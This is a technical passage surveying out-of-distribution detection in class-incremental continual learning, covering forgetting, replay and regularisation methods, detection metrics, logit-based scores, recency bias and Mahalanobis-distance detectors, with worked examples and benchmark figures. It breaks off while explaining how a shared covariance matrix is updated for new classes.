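# Out-of-distribution detection in continual learning: design principles and benchmarks

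## What it means to detect unfamiliar inputs while still learning

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection in continual learning is the problem of building a classifier that keeps learning new classes and can recognise an input that belongs to none of the classes it has learned so far. It combines two branches of machine learning. Continual learning means training a neural network on a sequence of datasets without losing what it learned from the earlier ones. OOD detection means telling whether an input resembles the network's training data.

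Malware analysis requires both detecting unfamiliar programs and continuing to learn. Antivirus companies sort malicious programs into families, groups that share much of their code and behave alike, and new families keep appearing. The Zeus banking trojan alone has branched into 556 versions in 35 families since 2006, according to *On the Limitations of Continual Learning for Malware Classification* (2022). In *MADAR* (2025), Rahman, Coull and colleagues tested classifiers that start with 50 families and learn five more in each of ten later rounds of training.

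After its first round of training, such a classifier may receive a program from a 53rd family. A standard classifier has no output for "none of these", so it assigns the program to one of its 50 known families. *MDENet* (2023), a study of unknown malware families, describes this as the usual outcome. A better system would flag the program as unfamiliar and pass it to an analyst. Once the next round of training adds families 51 to 55, the same program belongs to a known family, and flagging it would be a mistake.

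The detector must also keep recognising the first 50 malware families. Rahman and colleagues describe a "retrograde malware attack" on detectors whose owners update them with new samples only. The updates erase the network's ability to recognise older malware, so an attacker can release the old programs again, perhaps slightly modified, and get them past the detector.

### The task stream and its three settings

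A continual learner receives a stream of tasks $\mathcal{D}^{(1)}, \dots, \mathcal{D}^{(B)}$. Each task is a batch of new training data, usually labelled examples of a few new classes, and in the standard set-up no class appears in two tasks. If $Y_b$ is the set of classes in task $b$, the learner must recognise every class in $\mathcal{Y}_b = Y_1 \cup \dots \cup Y_b$ after finishing that task. By then it has lost access to most, and often all, of the data from earlier tasks.

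How hard it is to detect unfamiliar inputs depends heavily on what information comes with a test input. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (van de Ven and Tolias, 2019) distinguishes three settings on this basis and illustrates them with MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, which it splits into five tasks of two digits each.

| Setting | Does the network receive the task label at test time? | Question in the digit example |
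|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | Yes | Is this a 0 or a 1? |
| Domain-incremental | No, and it need not work it out | Is this digit even or odd? |
| Class-incremental | No, and it must in effect work it out | Which of the ten digits is this? |

Task-incremental learning is the easiest, because the network only chooses between classes that it learned together. In class-incremental learning, it must also distinguish classes from different tasks, such as a 1 and a 7. The malware classifier that gains five families at a time is an example of class-incremental learning, and most research on combining continual learning with OOD detection uses this setting.

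Domain-incremental learning keeps the classes fixed but changes what their members look like. An example is a detector that classifies software as malicious or harmless and is updated monthly. This affects what "unfamiliar" means. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) separates covariate shift, where a known class takes on a new appearance, from semantic shift, where a new class appears. For a classifier of cats and dogs, a dog in a raincoat against a dark background is a covariate shift, and a fox is a semantic shift. Some authors count both as OOD. Class-incremental research focuses mainly on semantic shift. There, an in-distribution (ID) input belongs to one of the classes the network has been learning so far, and an OOD input belongs to none of them.

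### Two duties and a moving target

Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Open-World Continual Learning*, define the joint problem as class-incremental learning with the ability to detect OOD inputs. In ordinary class-incremental learning the classifier maps every input to some class in $\mathcal{Y}_b$. In the joint problem it has one more possible answer, $O$, for "none of these":

$$f: \mathcal{X} \to \mathcal{Y}_b \cup \{O\}$$

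After every task, the system faces test inputs both from all the classes seen so far and from outside them. It can err by assigning an ID input to the wrong class, flagging an ID input as OOD, or accepting an OOD input. A system that flags everything never accepts an OOD input, but it is useless because it also rejects every ID input, so detection and classification need to be measured together.

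In continual learning, unlike in ordinary OOD detection, the boundary between known and unknown moves. Udayangani, Salim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Continual Learning* that today's OOD inputs may come from classes that the model will learn in a future task and must then treat as ID. The correct answer for the program from the 53rd family changes from $O$ to "family 53" between one round and the next, even though the program is the same. Training also changes the network the detector relies on, and the detector has to adjust with little or no old data available for checking it.

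*FARM* (2026), which classifies malware families, both detects unknown classes and learns to recognise them. When enough unfamiliar samples form a tight cluster, it adds the cluster's centre to its list of families so that later samples can match it. Once more samples have accumulated, it retrains the network on the original data and the new family. The paper does not present it as a full continual learning system, since it does not go through long sequences of tasks with explicit protection against forgetting. Most research studies these long sequences but leaves out the step of labelling flagged inputs. Kim and colleagues and Udayangani and colleagues both assume that people or some other process outside the model will supply labelled training data for each new task.

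### Features, logits and the familiarity score

A classification network has two parts. The feature extractor $h$ turns an input $x$ into a vector of numbers, its features. The head, the last layer, multiplies the features by a matrix of weights $w$ and so produces one raw output, or logit, per class:

$$f(x) = w^{\top} h(x)$$

The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the class with the largest logit is the prediction. When a new task adds five classes, the head gains five outputs. Old and new classes usually share the feature extractor, so training on a new task can change an old class's features as well as its logits.

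A detector adds a familiarity score $S(x)$, a number that is higher the more an input resembles the training data. With a threshold $\eta$, the rule is

$$\text{accept } x \text{ as ID if } S(x) \ge \eta, \text{ otherwise flag it as OOD.}$$

The largest class probability is one possible score. Suppose a network with three classes gives one input the logits 4, 1 and 0, and another the logits 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8. The largest probabilities are about 0.94 and 0.40, so a threshold of 0.7 accepts the first input and flags the second. This method fails when the network gives a class high probability on an unfamiliar input, which neural networks often do.

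Papers differ on whether familiar inputs get high or low scores. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning* (Gupta, Balia and colleagues, 2025) gives one formula that flags high scores and another that flags low ones. The energy score, a widely used detector, is low for familiar inputs in its usual form. Multiplying such a score by −1 makes it high for familiar inputs and changes nothing else.

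### Forgetting

A network forgets when training on a new task lowers its performance on earlier ones. The training moves the network's weights towards values that suit the new data, and ordinary training does nothing to keep them near values that suited the old data. In *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) recount that Hinton and colleagues hoped in 1986 that forgetting would be mild, because the effects of many small weight changes on the old tasks might cancel out. McCloskey and Cohen in 1989, and Ratcliff in 1990, showed instead that even a little training on new data caused drastic losses, far worse than in people. McCloskey and Cohen called the effect "catastrophic".

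The digit example shows that a network can lose almost everything it learned from earlier tasks. When van de Ven and Tolias trained a network on the five tasks in turn with no protection against forgetting, it classified 19.9% of test digits correctly in the class-incremental setting, about the score it would get by classifying only the last two digits correctly. The same network reached 97.9% when trained on the data of all tasks together, so it had ample capacity for ten digits. The task-incremental setting, which supplies the task label, is much easier, and the unprotected network reached 87.2% there.

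Companies often avoid the problem by keeping all the data and retraining from scratch, but each round takes more computation than the last. Too much protection is also harmful, because a network whose weights cannot change learns nothing new. Researchers call this tension between retaining old knowledge and learning new things the stability-plasticity dilemma.

### Three families of continual learning methods

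Gupta and colleagues group the defences against forgetting into memory, regularisation and architecture.

**Memory-based methods** keep something from earlier tasks and use it again. The simplest is experience replay, which stores a few old examples in a replay buffer and mixes them into the training on each new task:

$$L_{\text{total}}(\theta) = \alpha\,L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{buffer}}(\theta)$$

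Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, the first term is the classification loss on the new data, the second is the loss on the buffer, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. Other methods store features instead of raw inputs, or train a second network to generate imitation examples. Replay is effective, but it needs storage, and privacy rules may forbid keeping old data.

**Regularisation-based methods** add a penalty for moving away from the previous model. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) applies it to the network's outputs. Before training on a new task, it saves a copy of the old network. It then runs the new task's inputs through that copy and trains the new network to reproduce the old probabilities as well as to learn the new labels. The added loss for an input $x$ is

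$$-\sum_{c \in \mathcal{Y}_{b-1}} p_{\text{old}}(c \mid x)\,\log p_{\text{new}}(c \mid x)$$

In distillation, one network learns to match another's probabilities. It needs no stored examples, but it works best when the inputs of different tasks have a similar structure, because it compares the two networks only on new inputs.

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to the weights themselves:

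$$\sum_k \Omega_k \left(\theta_k - \theta_k^{\text{old}}\right)^2$$

The factor $\Omega_k$ estimates how much weight $k$ matters for the earlier tasks. If one weight has an importance of 10 and another has 0.1, moving the first by 0.1 adds the same penalty as moving the second by 1. The network therefore learns new tasks mainly by changing weights that matter little for the earlier ones.

In the class-incremental version of the digit example, van de Ven and Tolias found that LwF and the weight penalties failed completely, while methods that replayed old or generated data did well. van de Ven and colleagues attribute the weakness of weight penalties to the need to distinguish classes from different tasks. A penalty can preserve the network's ability to tell a 0 from a 1, but it doesn't train the network to tell either from a 7.

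**Architecture-based methods** assign different parts of the network to different tasks. Some use a binary mask $M$ to mark the weights to freeze, with the condition $M \odot \phi_b = M \odot \phi_{b-1}$, where $\phi_b$ are the feature extractor's weights after task $b$ and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. PiggyBack, for instance, learns a separate mask for each task over one shared network. Other methods add modules. Progressive neural networks add a new network for every task and connect it to the earlier ones. This separation protects old tasks very well, but the model can grow with every task. Some of these methods also need the task label at test time to select the right part of the network, and this label isn't available in class-incremental learning.

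Many methods fall into more than one of these categories. iCaRL, for example, keeps a buffer, uses distillation during training, and assigns each input to the class with the nearest average feature vector.

### Measuring detection and classification

Two numbers usually summarize a detector's performance. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. A perfect detector reaches 100%, and guessing gives 50%. FPR95, for which lower is better, is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as familiar when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs.

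Suppose a detector scores 20 ID inputs and five OOD inputs. The OOD inputs score 0.70, 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. Sixteen of the ID inputs score above 0.70, and the other four score 0.60, 0.55, 0.40 and 0.15. The AUROC is the share of the 100 possible ID-OOD pairs in which the ID input scores higher. That is true of all 80 pairs involving the top sixteen ID inputs, and of 4, 4, 3 and 1 pairs for the other four, so the AUROC is 92%. The highest threshold that accepts 95% of the ID inputs, or 19 out of 20, is 0.40. Two of the five OOD inputs score above it, so the FPR95 is 40%.

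A detector with an AUROC of 92% can still accept two in five unfamiliar inputs when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. FPR95 depends on the ID inputs that look least familiar, while AUROC averages over all of them. In a continual learner, these inputs often belong to old classes, so the difference between the two measures matters in practice.

For classification, let $A_j^t$ be the accuracy on task $j$ after training on task $t$. Averaging over the tasks seen so far gives the accuracy at step $t$, and averaging that over all $T$ steps gives the average incremental accuracy (AIA):

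$$\text{AIA} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\frac{1}{t}\sum_{j=1}^{t} A_j^t\right)$$

An invented run with three tasks of equal size could look like this:

| After training on | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 90% | – | – | 90% |
| Task 2 | 70% | 90% | – | 80% |
| Task 3 | 50% | 70% | 90% | 70% |

The AIA is the mean of the last column, 80%, although the finished model classifies only 70% of inputs correctly. Accuracy has fallen by 40 points on task 1 and 20 points on task 2 since the network learned them, so average forgetting is 30 points. Reporting forgetting separately is useful because average accuracy can hide it. In an example from van de Ven and colleagues, a model with 0% accuracy on the first task and 100% on the second has the same average as a model that learned the first task perfectly and then nothing more.

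None of these accuracy figures measures how a system handles OOD inputs, so a system with a high AIA can still accept every OOD input it receives. AUROC and FPR95 don't measure whether the system assigns accepted inputs to the right class.

### How the two problems came together

For a long time, continual learning research tested models only on known classes, so the models never had to detect unfamiliar inputs. Detection research, as *CONCLAD* (2024) notes, mostly relied on one fixed split between old and new classes. In *Continual Novelty Detection* (2021), Aljundi, Olmeda Reino and colleagues observed that researchers had studied novelty detection only offline, with a model that does not change. They defined the continual version of the problem and compared several detectors under different continual learning settings.

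Among other attempts, Udayangani and colleagues cite ORE (2021), an object detector that keeps stored features for every past class, and MORE (2022), which gives each task its own head and uses buffered examples from other tasks as OOD training data. They object that earlier methods either attached a standard detector to a continual learner without adapting it or depended on stored data. Kim and colleagues argued that a class-incremental learner that can tell which task an input belongs to is already doing a form of OOD detection, so the two problems are connected by more than a shared application. *OpenCIL* (Miao, Pang and colleagues, 2024) later compared many combinations of learners and detectors systematically, as did a subsequent study by Gupta and colleagues.

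### Where detection can enter

Gupta and colleagues classify detectors by the stage at which they act. Output-based detectors, which they call inference-time methods, leave the trained network unchanged and compute the familiarity score from its current logits or activations. One such detector uses the largest class probability as the score. Most need no stored data and little or no adjustment after a task, but any distortion in the network's outputs carries over to their scores. One such distortion is recency bias, the tendency to give recently learned classes higher outputs than old ones.

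Statistics-based detectors, or calibration-time methods, compare an input's features with stored means, covariances or examples of the known classes. If $\mu_c$ is the average feature vector of class $c$, a simple score is

$$S(x) = -\min_{c \in \mathcal{Y}_b} \lVert h(x) - \mu_c \rVert$$

The minus sign makes a small distance count as high familiarity. Each new task requires new statistics, and the old ones can become outdated because a known class's features shift during later training, which is called feature drift.

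Training-time methods change the loss or the training data so that OOD inputs become easier to separate. Outlier exposure adds images from outside the known classes and trains the network to spread its probabilities evenly over all classes for those images. In a continual learner, the same round of training must teach the new classes, preserve the old ones, and separate both from everything else. Training-time methods still need a score at test time, so they work together with an output-based or statistics-based detector. Miao and colleagues, for example, freeze the continual learner, train an extra detection head on its features, and compute the familiarity score from that head, which leaves the learner's own classifications unchanged.

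## Detectors that read the network's output

Output-based detectors are the easiest to add to a continual learner because they need no second model and no change to training. Their main weakness is recency bias, which can make unfamiliar inputs look more familiar than inputs from old classes.

### Four scores computed from the logits

Let $f_c(x)$ be the logit of class $c$ for input $x$, $C$ the number of classes learned so far, and $p_c(x)$ the softmax probability of class $c$. Four scores are in common use.

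| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability (MSP) | $S(x) = \max_c p_c(x)$ |
| Maximum logit (MaxLogit) | $S(x) = \max_c f_c(x)$ |
| Energy | $S(x) = T \log \sum_c e^{f_c(x)/T}$ |
| Entropy | $S(x) = \sum_c p_c(x) \log p_c(x)$ |

MSP depends only on the differences between logits. Adding 10 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so MSP gives the same score to an input with low logits for all classes as to one with high logits for all classes, provided the differences are the same. MaxLogit distinguishes the two because it uses the largest logit without converting it to a probability.

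Energy is a smoothed maximum of the logits, and the temperature $T$ sets the amount of smoothing. As $T$ approaches zero, the score approaches MaxLogit. At the usual value of 1, it exceeds the largest logit by at most $\log C$, and it is closer to that limit when many classes have similar logits.

Entropy uses every class probability. The probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0.17, 0.17, 0.17) have the same MSP, but their entropy scores are about −0.69 and −1.24. An input split evenly between two classes therefore counts as more familiar than one with half its probability on one class and the rest spread over three others.

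All four scores include new classes automatically, because each new class adds a logit to the head. The added logits also change the scale of the scores. If every logit is zero, the energy score is 2.3 with ten classes and 4.6 with a hundred, while MSP falls from 0.1 to 0.01. A threshold chosen early in the sequence may therefore not suit the later network.

### ODIN, ReAct and DICE

Other detectors first change the input, the activations or the weights, and then compute one of the scores above.

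ODIN changes the input. It divides the logits by a large temperature $T$, often 1,000, and finds the predicted class $\hat{y}$. It then shifts every pixel by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the probability of that class, runs the network again, and takes the largest probability:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x \log p_{\hat{y}}(x; T)\right), \qquad S(x) = \max_c p_c(\tilde{x}; T)$$

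The shift tends to raise the score of a familiar image more than that of an unfamiliar one. The high temperature also changes what the score measures. When $T$ is large,

$$\max_c p_c(x; T) \approx \frac{1}{C} + \frac{\max_c f_c(x) - \bar{f}(x)}{C\,T}$$

where $\bar{f}(x)$ is the mean logit. The score then ranks inputs by how far the largest logit stands above the average. ODIN costs more than the plain scores, since each test input needs a gradient calculation and a second pass through the network.

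ReAct limits the activations. An unfamiliar input sometimes produces a few very large features, which inflate the logits. ReAct replaces each feature above a limit $\tau$ with $\tau$ itself and computes the logits from the result:

$$h'(x) = \min\{h(x), \tau\}, \qquad f'(x) = w^{\top} h'(x)$$

Suppose a class has a weight of 0.5 for each of three features. An unfamiliar input with the features (1, 2, 9) gets a logit of 6.0, so it looks more familiar than a training-like input with the features (2, 3, 2.5), whose logit is 3.75. Limiting each feature to 3 lowers the first logit to 3.0 and leaves the second unchanged. The limit is a percentile of the activations on familiar data, such as the 90th.

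DICE trims the weights of the head. It estimates how much each weight contributes to a class's logit on the training data, keeps the largest contributors, and sets the others to zero. With a mask $M$ of ones and zeros, the logits become

$$f'(x) = (M \odot w)^{\top} h(x)$$

The aim is to remove many small contributions that carry little information about the class but can add up to a high logit for an unfamiliar input.

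The plain scores need no training data and no update after a new task. ODIN needs no training data either, but someone has to choose its temperature and step size. ReAct and DICE depend on activations, which change with later training, so they need new settings.

| Detector | What to update after a task |
|---|---|
| MSP, MaxLogit, energy, entropy | Nothing |
| ODIN | Nothing, if the temperature and step size stay fixed |
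| ReAct | The clipping limit, from a new activation percentile |
| DICE | The mask, which must also cover the weights of the new classes |

Benchmarks use different data for this update. Gupta and colleagues recompute ReAct's limit from the current task's data alone and overwrite the previous value. Miao and colleagues use the current task's data and the replay buffer. A limit based only on new classes could be wrong for old classes if their activations have a different range, and including the buffer partly protects against this.

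### How recency bias reverses the scores

Recency bias arises largely because new classes dominate the training data. In the experiments of Miao and colleagues on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, each class has 500 training images and the replay buffer holds 2,000 images in total. If the network learns ten classes at a time, the 90 old classes have about 22 images each in the buffer during the last task, while each new class has 500. Training on this mixture raises the logits of new classes and lowers those of old ones, including for inputs that belong to neither.

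An invented example with two old and two new classes shows how recency bias can affect detection. With the old classes listed first, the network gives an image of the first old class the logits (3.0, 1.0, 2.5, 2.0) and an unknown image the logits (0.5, 0.2, 4.0, 1.0). Their largest probabilities are 0.47 and 0.91, so the unknown image looks more familiar. Suppose recency bias has added 2 to both new-class logits. Subtracting 2 from them changes the largest probabilities to 0.79 for the old-class image and 0.70 for the unknown image, so the old-class image now correctly scores higher.

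The other scores reverse in the same way:

| Score | Old-class image | Unknown image | Old-class image, corrected | Unknown image, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.47 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| MaxLogit | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Energy ($T = 1$) | 3.75 | 4.10 | 3.24 | 2.36 |
| Entropy | −1.19 | −0.41 | −0.73 | −0.91 |
| Largest logit minus mean logit | 0.88 | 2.58 | 1.88 | 1.58 |

The last row is the quantity that ODIN approximates at a high temperature when its change to the input is left out. Before the correction, no threshold on any of these scores can accept the old-class image and flag the unknown one, because all the scores are computed from the same distorted logits. ReAct and DICE don't correct the bias directly, since they apply the same rule to old and new classes.

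The network classifies the old-class image correctly before and after the correction, since the first logit is the largest each time. Recency bias can therefore damage detection before it causes any classification error. It does so by lowering the network's confidence on the old-class image and raising it on the unknown one.

Miao and colleagues measured both effects in iCaRL. They recorded its average confidence on test images of every learned class and on OOD images from six other datasets, including handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. Its confidence was often lower on images of old classes than on OOD images. When it classified OOD images, its confidence was much higher for those it assigned to new classes than for those it assigned to old ones. Both problems grew as the number of tasks increased.

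This bias also appears in networks without a replay buffer. Udayangani and colleagues found it in one whose pre-trained feature extractor stayed frozen. After training, they measured FPR95 separately for each task, treating only that task's classes as familiar. More OOD inputs passed as familiar when the task was old than when it was recent. Freezing the feature extractor therefore does not remove the bias, since the parts that still train can also produce it.

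### Detection falls early, accuracy keeps falling

The bias builds up over the sequence of tasks, so a single measurement at the end shows little of how it developed. Miao and colleagues tested four detectors after every task and compared them with the same detectors on a network trained on all the data at once. All four got worse as tasks accumulated. The researchers attribute this to the detectors mistaking old-class images for OOD and the network assigning OOD images to new classes.

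For iCaRL on CIFAR-100, the detection AUROC fell quickly over the first few tasks and then levelled off, while classification accuracy kept falling quickly until the end. Miao and colleagues explain that recovering the class of a forgotten image is harder than distinguishing the image from an OOD one. They argue that once the network has forgotten a class to a certain degree, further forgetting has little effect on detection.

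Part of the contrast may come from the measures. Classification gets harder with every task because the network must choose among more classes, even if it forgets nothing. Detection remains a choice between two answers, and guessing always gives an AUROC of 50%. A levelling AUROC is therefore weak evidence that the detector has become usefully stable, because it may have settled at a poor level.

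### Known, forgotten and unknown inputs

An image of an old class can still be familiar to the network, or the network may have forgotten it. Aljundi and colleagues designed their 2021 benchmark to separate these cases. After each task, they divide test images into three sets:

- The known set contains images of any learned class that the network now classifies correctly.
- The forgotten set contains images of earlier tasks that the network classified correctly just after learning their task and now gets wrong.
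- The unknown set contains images of classes from tasks that the network has not yet learned.

An image that the network never classified correctly belongs to none of these sets if its class has already appeared. Forgotten images are ID under the usual definition, because the network has trained on their classes. Most benchmarks include them in the AUROC, along with all other misclassified images. Leaving them out of the known set makes detection easier, so the AUROC figures of Aljundi and colleagues are not directly comparable with those of other studies.

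The experiments used two task sequences. One splits TinyImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes, into ten tasks of 20 classes. The other consists of eight datasets covering flowers, scenes, birds, cars, aircraft, human actions, letters and house numbers. In the task-incremental setting, each task has its own head, and the learners were LwF, a weight penalty called Memory Aware Synapses (MAS), and plain training without protection against forgetting. In the class-incremental setting, all classes share one head, and the learners replay 25 or 50 stored images per class. The four detectors were MSP, ODIN, a detector based on distances between features, and a generative model that learns the distribution of the inputs.

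MSP, the simplest of the four, worked best overall, although more elaborate detectors usually beat it when the network does not change. The following figures are its average AUROC on TinyImageNet, in networks whose heads had no bias terms, with known images from earlier tasks and from the latest task measured separately:

| Learner | Setting | Earlier tasks | Latest task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | Task-incremental | 66.1% | 81.6% |
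| MAS | Task-incremental | 78.1% | 76.7% |
| LwF | Task-incremental | 79.7% | 80.5% |
| Replay, 25 images per class | Class-incremental | 78.4% | 70.5% |
| Replay, 50 images per class | Class-incremental | 80.1% | 69.8% |

Without protection against forgetting, images from earlier tasks were much harder to tell from unknown ones, even though the network still classified every image in this comparison correctly. MAS and LwF closed most of that gap. They also worsened detection on the latest task, slightly for LwF and by about five points for MAS, so the stability-plasticity dilemma applies to detection too.

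With replay, the latest task was harder to separate from unknown images than the earlier ones. Aljundi and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning new classes while maintaining performance on the replayed ones. The result seems to contradict the finding that old classes get low confidence, but the selection of images probably explains much of the difference. The network that replayed 25 images per class ended with an average accuracy of only 26.2%, so the known set left out most old-class images. The remaining ones were those the network had retained best. Even for these images, detection got worse over the sequence of tasks, though more slowly with a larger buffer.

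Separate heads can also make scores hard to compare across tasks. On the eight datasets, ODIN was the best detector when the comparison used only the latest task or only the earlier ones, but it did worse than MSP when the comparison included known images from all tasks. Aljundi and colleagues conclude that ODIN's scores depend heavily on which head produced them. A score of 0.8 may mean something different from one head than from another, so a single threshold for both would treat their tasks unequally.

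For forgotten images, the benchmark reports the detection error, which is the average of the two error rates at the threshold that minimizes it. Guessing gives 50%. With 25 replayed images per class, MSP's error in separating forgotten from known images rose from 21.3% after the second task to 30.8% after the last. MSP did little better than guessing at separating forgotten images from unknown ones, which belong to classes the network had never encountered. Its error there was 46.3% after the second task and barely changed afterwards.

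Flagging a forgotten image usually counts as a false alarm because its class is known, but the flag prevents a classification error, since the network would have assigned the image to the wrong class. Aljundi and colleagues suggest that a system able to identify forgotten inputs could use them to relearn what it has lost. The system would first have to distinguish these inputs from images of new classes, which none of the four detectors could do reliably on TinyImageNet.

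Forgotten images were much easier to separate from unknown ones on the eight-dataset sequence, where ODIN's error was only 2.1% late in the sequence with MAS. One explanation is that the unknown images in this sequence came from other datasets and looked different overall, whereas in TinyImageNet they came from the same source as the known images. A plot of the features fits this explanation. Unknown TinyImageNet images lay between the clusters of known classes, and forgotten images lay at the edges of the clusters to which the network now wrongly assigned them.

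### Correcting the bias through the head's weights

The logit of a class in a head without bias terms has three parts:

$$f_c(x) = \lVert h(x) \rVert \, \lVert w_c \rVert \cos \alpha_c$$

Here $\lVert h(x) \rVert$ is the length of the feature vector, $\lVert w_c \rVert$ is the length of the class's weight vector, and $\alpha_c$ is the angle between them. The length of the feature vector can help detection. Aljundi and colleagues found that known images had much longer feature vectors than unknown ones after the first task, but this difference disappeared later. They suggest this may be one reason MSP gets worse.

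The length of a class's weight vector does not depend on the input, but it raises or lowers that class's logit. If new classes have longer weight vectors than old ones, they gain an advantage on every image. Aljundi and colleagues tried a score that removes these lengths by averaging the cosines $\cos \alpha_c$, weighted by the class probabilities. Without protection against forgetting, the score raised the average AUROC from 71.0% to 72.5%. With 25 replayed images per class, it made almost no difference (76.4%, compared with 76.6% for MSP).

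He and Zhu, in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection In Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2022), proposed a fuller correction. It addresses recency bias and also a general loss of confidence, which they attribute to the constraints that protect a continual learner against forgetting. The detector works in five steps:

1. Compute the length of each class's weight vector, $\lVert w_c \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_j w_{jc}^2}$.
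2. Divide each logit by the length for its class, $\hat{f}_c(x) = f_c(x) / \lVert w_c \rVert$.
3. Apply the softmax function to the corrected logits. Find the largest probability, $\hat{p}_{\max}$, and the task to which its class belongs.
4. Take the probabilities of the $M$ classes in that task and compute $H = -\sum_{i=1}^{M} \hat{p}_i \log_M \hat{p}_i$.
5. Compute the familiarity score $S(x) = \hat{p}_{\max} / (H + \epsilon)$, where $\epsilon = 0.00001$ prevents division by zero.

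The published formula for $H$ lacks the minus sign, which is needed for a lower $H$ to mean a clearer choice, as the accompanying explanation says. Steps 1 and 2 correct the bias. Steps 4 and 5 rely on the network's ability to distinguish classes it learned together, which a continual learner often retains. For a familiar image, the network should therefore clearly favor one class over the others in the same task, which gives a low $H$ and a high score.

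In the earlier example, suppose the weight vectors of the old classes have length 1 and those of the new classes have length 2. The corrected logits are (3.0, 1.0, 1.25, 1.0) for the old-class image and (0.5, 0.2, 2.0, 0.5) for the unknown one. Their largest probabilities are 0.69 and 0.62, so the old-class image already ranks higher, but the gap is small. The values of $H$ are 0.69 and 0.82, which gives final scores of about 1.01 and 0.75.

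The method needs no old images and no retraining, because it takes all the weight lengths from the current head. It needs a record of which classes arrived in which task. But it can only correct a bias that appears in the lengths. If the feature extractor moves unknown images towards the new classes, their angles change and step 2 does not correct the error. The method also has less to correct in learners that already balance the weight lengths during training.

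He and Zhu tested it on CIFAR-100 with a learner that receives no human labels and instead trains on labels from clustering. The buffer held 2,000 images, and the classes of the next task served as the unknown ones. The average AUROC was:

| Detector | 5 classes per task | 10 classes per task | 20 classes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 67.9% | 68.5% | 68.1% |
| Energy | 70.7% | 71.4% | 70.6% |
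| ODIN | 72.3% | 71.5% | 71.5% |
| Bias correction alone | 70.8% | 71.3% | 69.9% |
| Within-task comparison alone | 71.2% | 71.9% | 70.6% |
| Both | 75.4% | 73.6% | 72.9% |

Bias correction alone improved on MSP by two to three points but remained worse than ODIN. The full method beat every alternative, and its lead was largest in the longest sequence, 20 tasks of five classes. Even there, its FPR95 was 79.3%, so it accepted about four in five unknown images.

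The method remained a strong baseline when Udayangani and colleagues re-ran it on a frozen pre-trained network with no replay buffer. They combined it with a head that passes each feature through a set of bell-shaped functions before weighting it. On CIFAR-100 split into five tasks, this combination reached an AUROC of 92.2%, compared with 91.3% for their own method. With an ordinary linear head, the results were mixed. On CUB-200, a dataset of 200 bird species, the method's AUROC was higher than MSP's with five tasks (80.4% against 79.3%) but lower with twenty (76.0% against 79.6%). The advantage that He and Zhu had found in long sequences did not appear on this network.

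## Detectors that store statistics of known classes

Several statistics-based detectors do not use the head, so a bias in its weights cannot distort their scores. The main weakness of stored statistics is feature drift.

### Mahalanobis distance

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, describe each class by its average feature vector and use a single measure of spread for all classes. Their score takes four steps:

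1. Run the training images through the feature extractor and average the features of each class, $\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} h(x_i)$, where $N_c$ is the number of images in class $c$.
2. Compute one covariance matrix from the deviations of all $N$ images from their own class means, $\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c \sum_{i:\,y_i=c} (h(x_i)-\mu_c)(h(x_i)-\mu_c)^{\top}$.
3. For a test input, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance to every class mean, $d_c(x) = (h(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h(x)-\mu_c)$.
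4. Take the smallest distance and reverse its sign, $S(x) = -\min_c d_c(x)$.

The covariance matrix makes the distance depend on direction. Suppose a class has its mean at (0, 0), with a standard deviation of 2 in the first feature and 0.5 in the second, and no correlation between them. An input at (3, 0) is 1.5 standard deviations from the mean, so its squared distance is 2.25. An input at (0, 2) is 4 standard deviations away, so its squared distance is 16. The input at (3, 0) is therefore more familiar, even though it is farther from the mean in Euclidean distance.

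The method assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution and that all classes have the same covariance. The score then equals the log density of the nearest class, apart from constants. Sharing the covariance also reduces the number of images needed per class. With 768 features, the covariance matrix has 295,296 distinct entries, far too many to estimate reliably from a few hundred images of one class.

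Lee and colleagues tested the score on a network trained on CIFAR-10, with images of house numbers as OOD inputs. The plain version had an FPR95 of 45.5%, better than MSP (67.5%) but much worse than ODIN (13.5%). Two additions lowered it to 3.6%. One changes the pixels slightly to move the input closer to the nearest class, much as ODIN does, and the other combines distances from several layers of the network. They tuned both additions on examples of the same OOD data. When they instead used altered versions of images like those in the training set, the FPR95 was 24.2%. A continual learner rarely has examples of the unfamiliar inputs it will meet, so 24.2% is the more relevant figure.

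Later variants address the Gaussian assumption. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) reports that the lengths of feature vectors vary far more, within and across classes, than they would under the fitted Gaussians. It therefore divides each vector by its length before computing the means, covariance and distances. The relative Mahalanobis score fits one more Gaussian to all classes together and subtracts the distance to it, which removes variation that has little to do with any particular class. These variants do well on networks that do not change. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) found a length-normalised Mahalanobis score best on six of eight such networks.

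### Adding new classes

A new class needs its own mean, which the system can compute from the new task's data alone. The shared covariance must then take in the spread of the new class. If $N_{\text{old}}$ images produced the old matrix and the new task has $N_{\text{new}}$ images, pooling by sample count gives

$$\Sigma \leftarrow \frac{N_{\text{old}}\,\Sigma_{\text{old}} + N_{\text{new}}\,\Sigma_{\text{new}}}{N_{\text{old}} + N_{\text{new}}}$$

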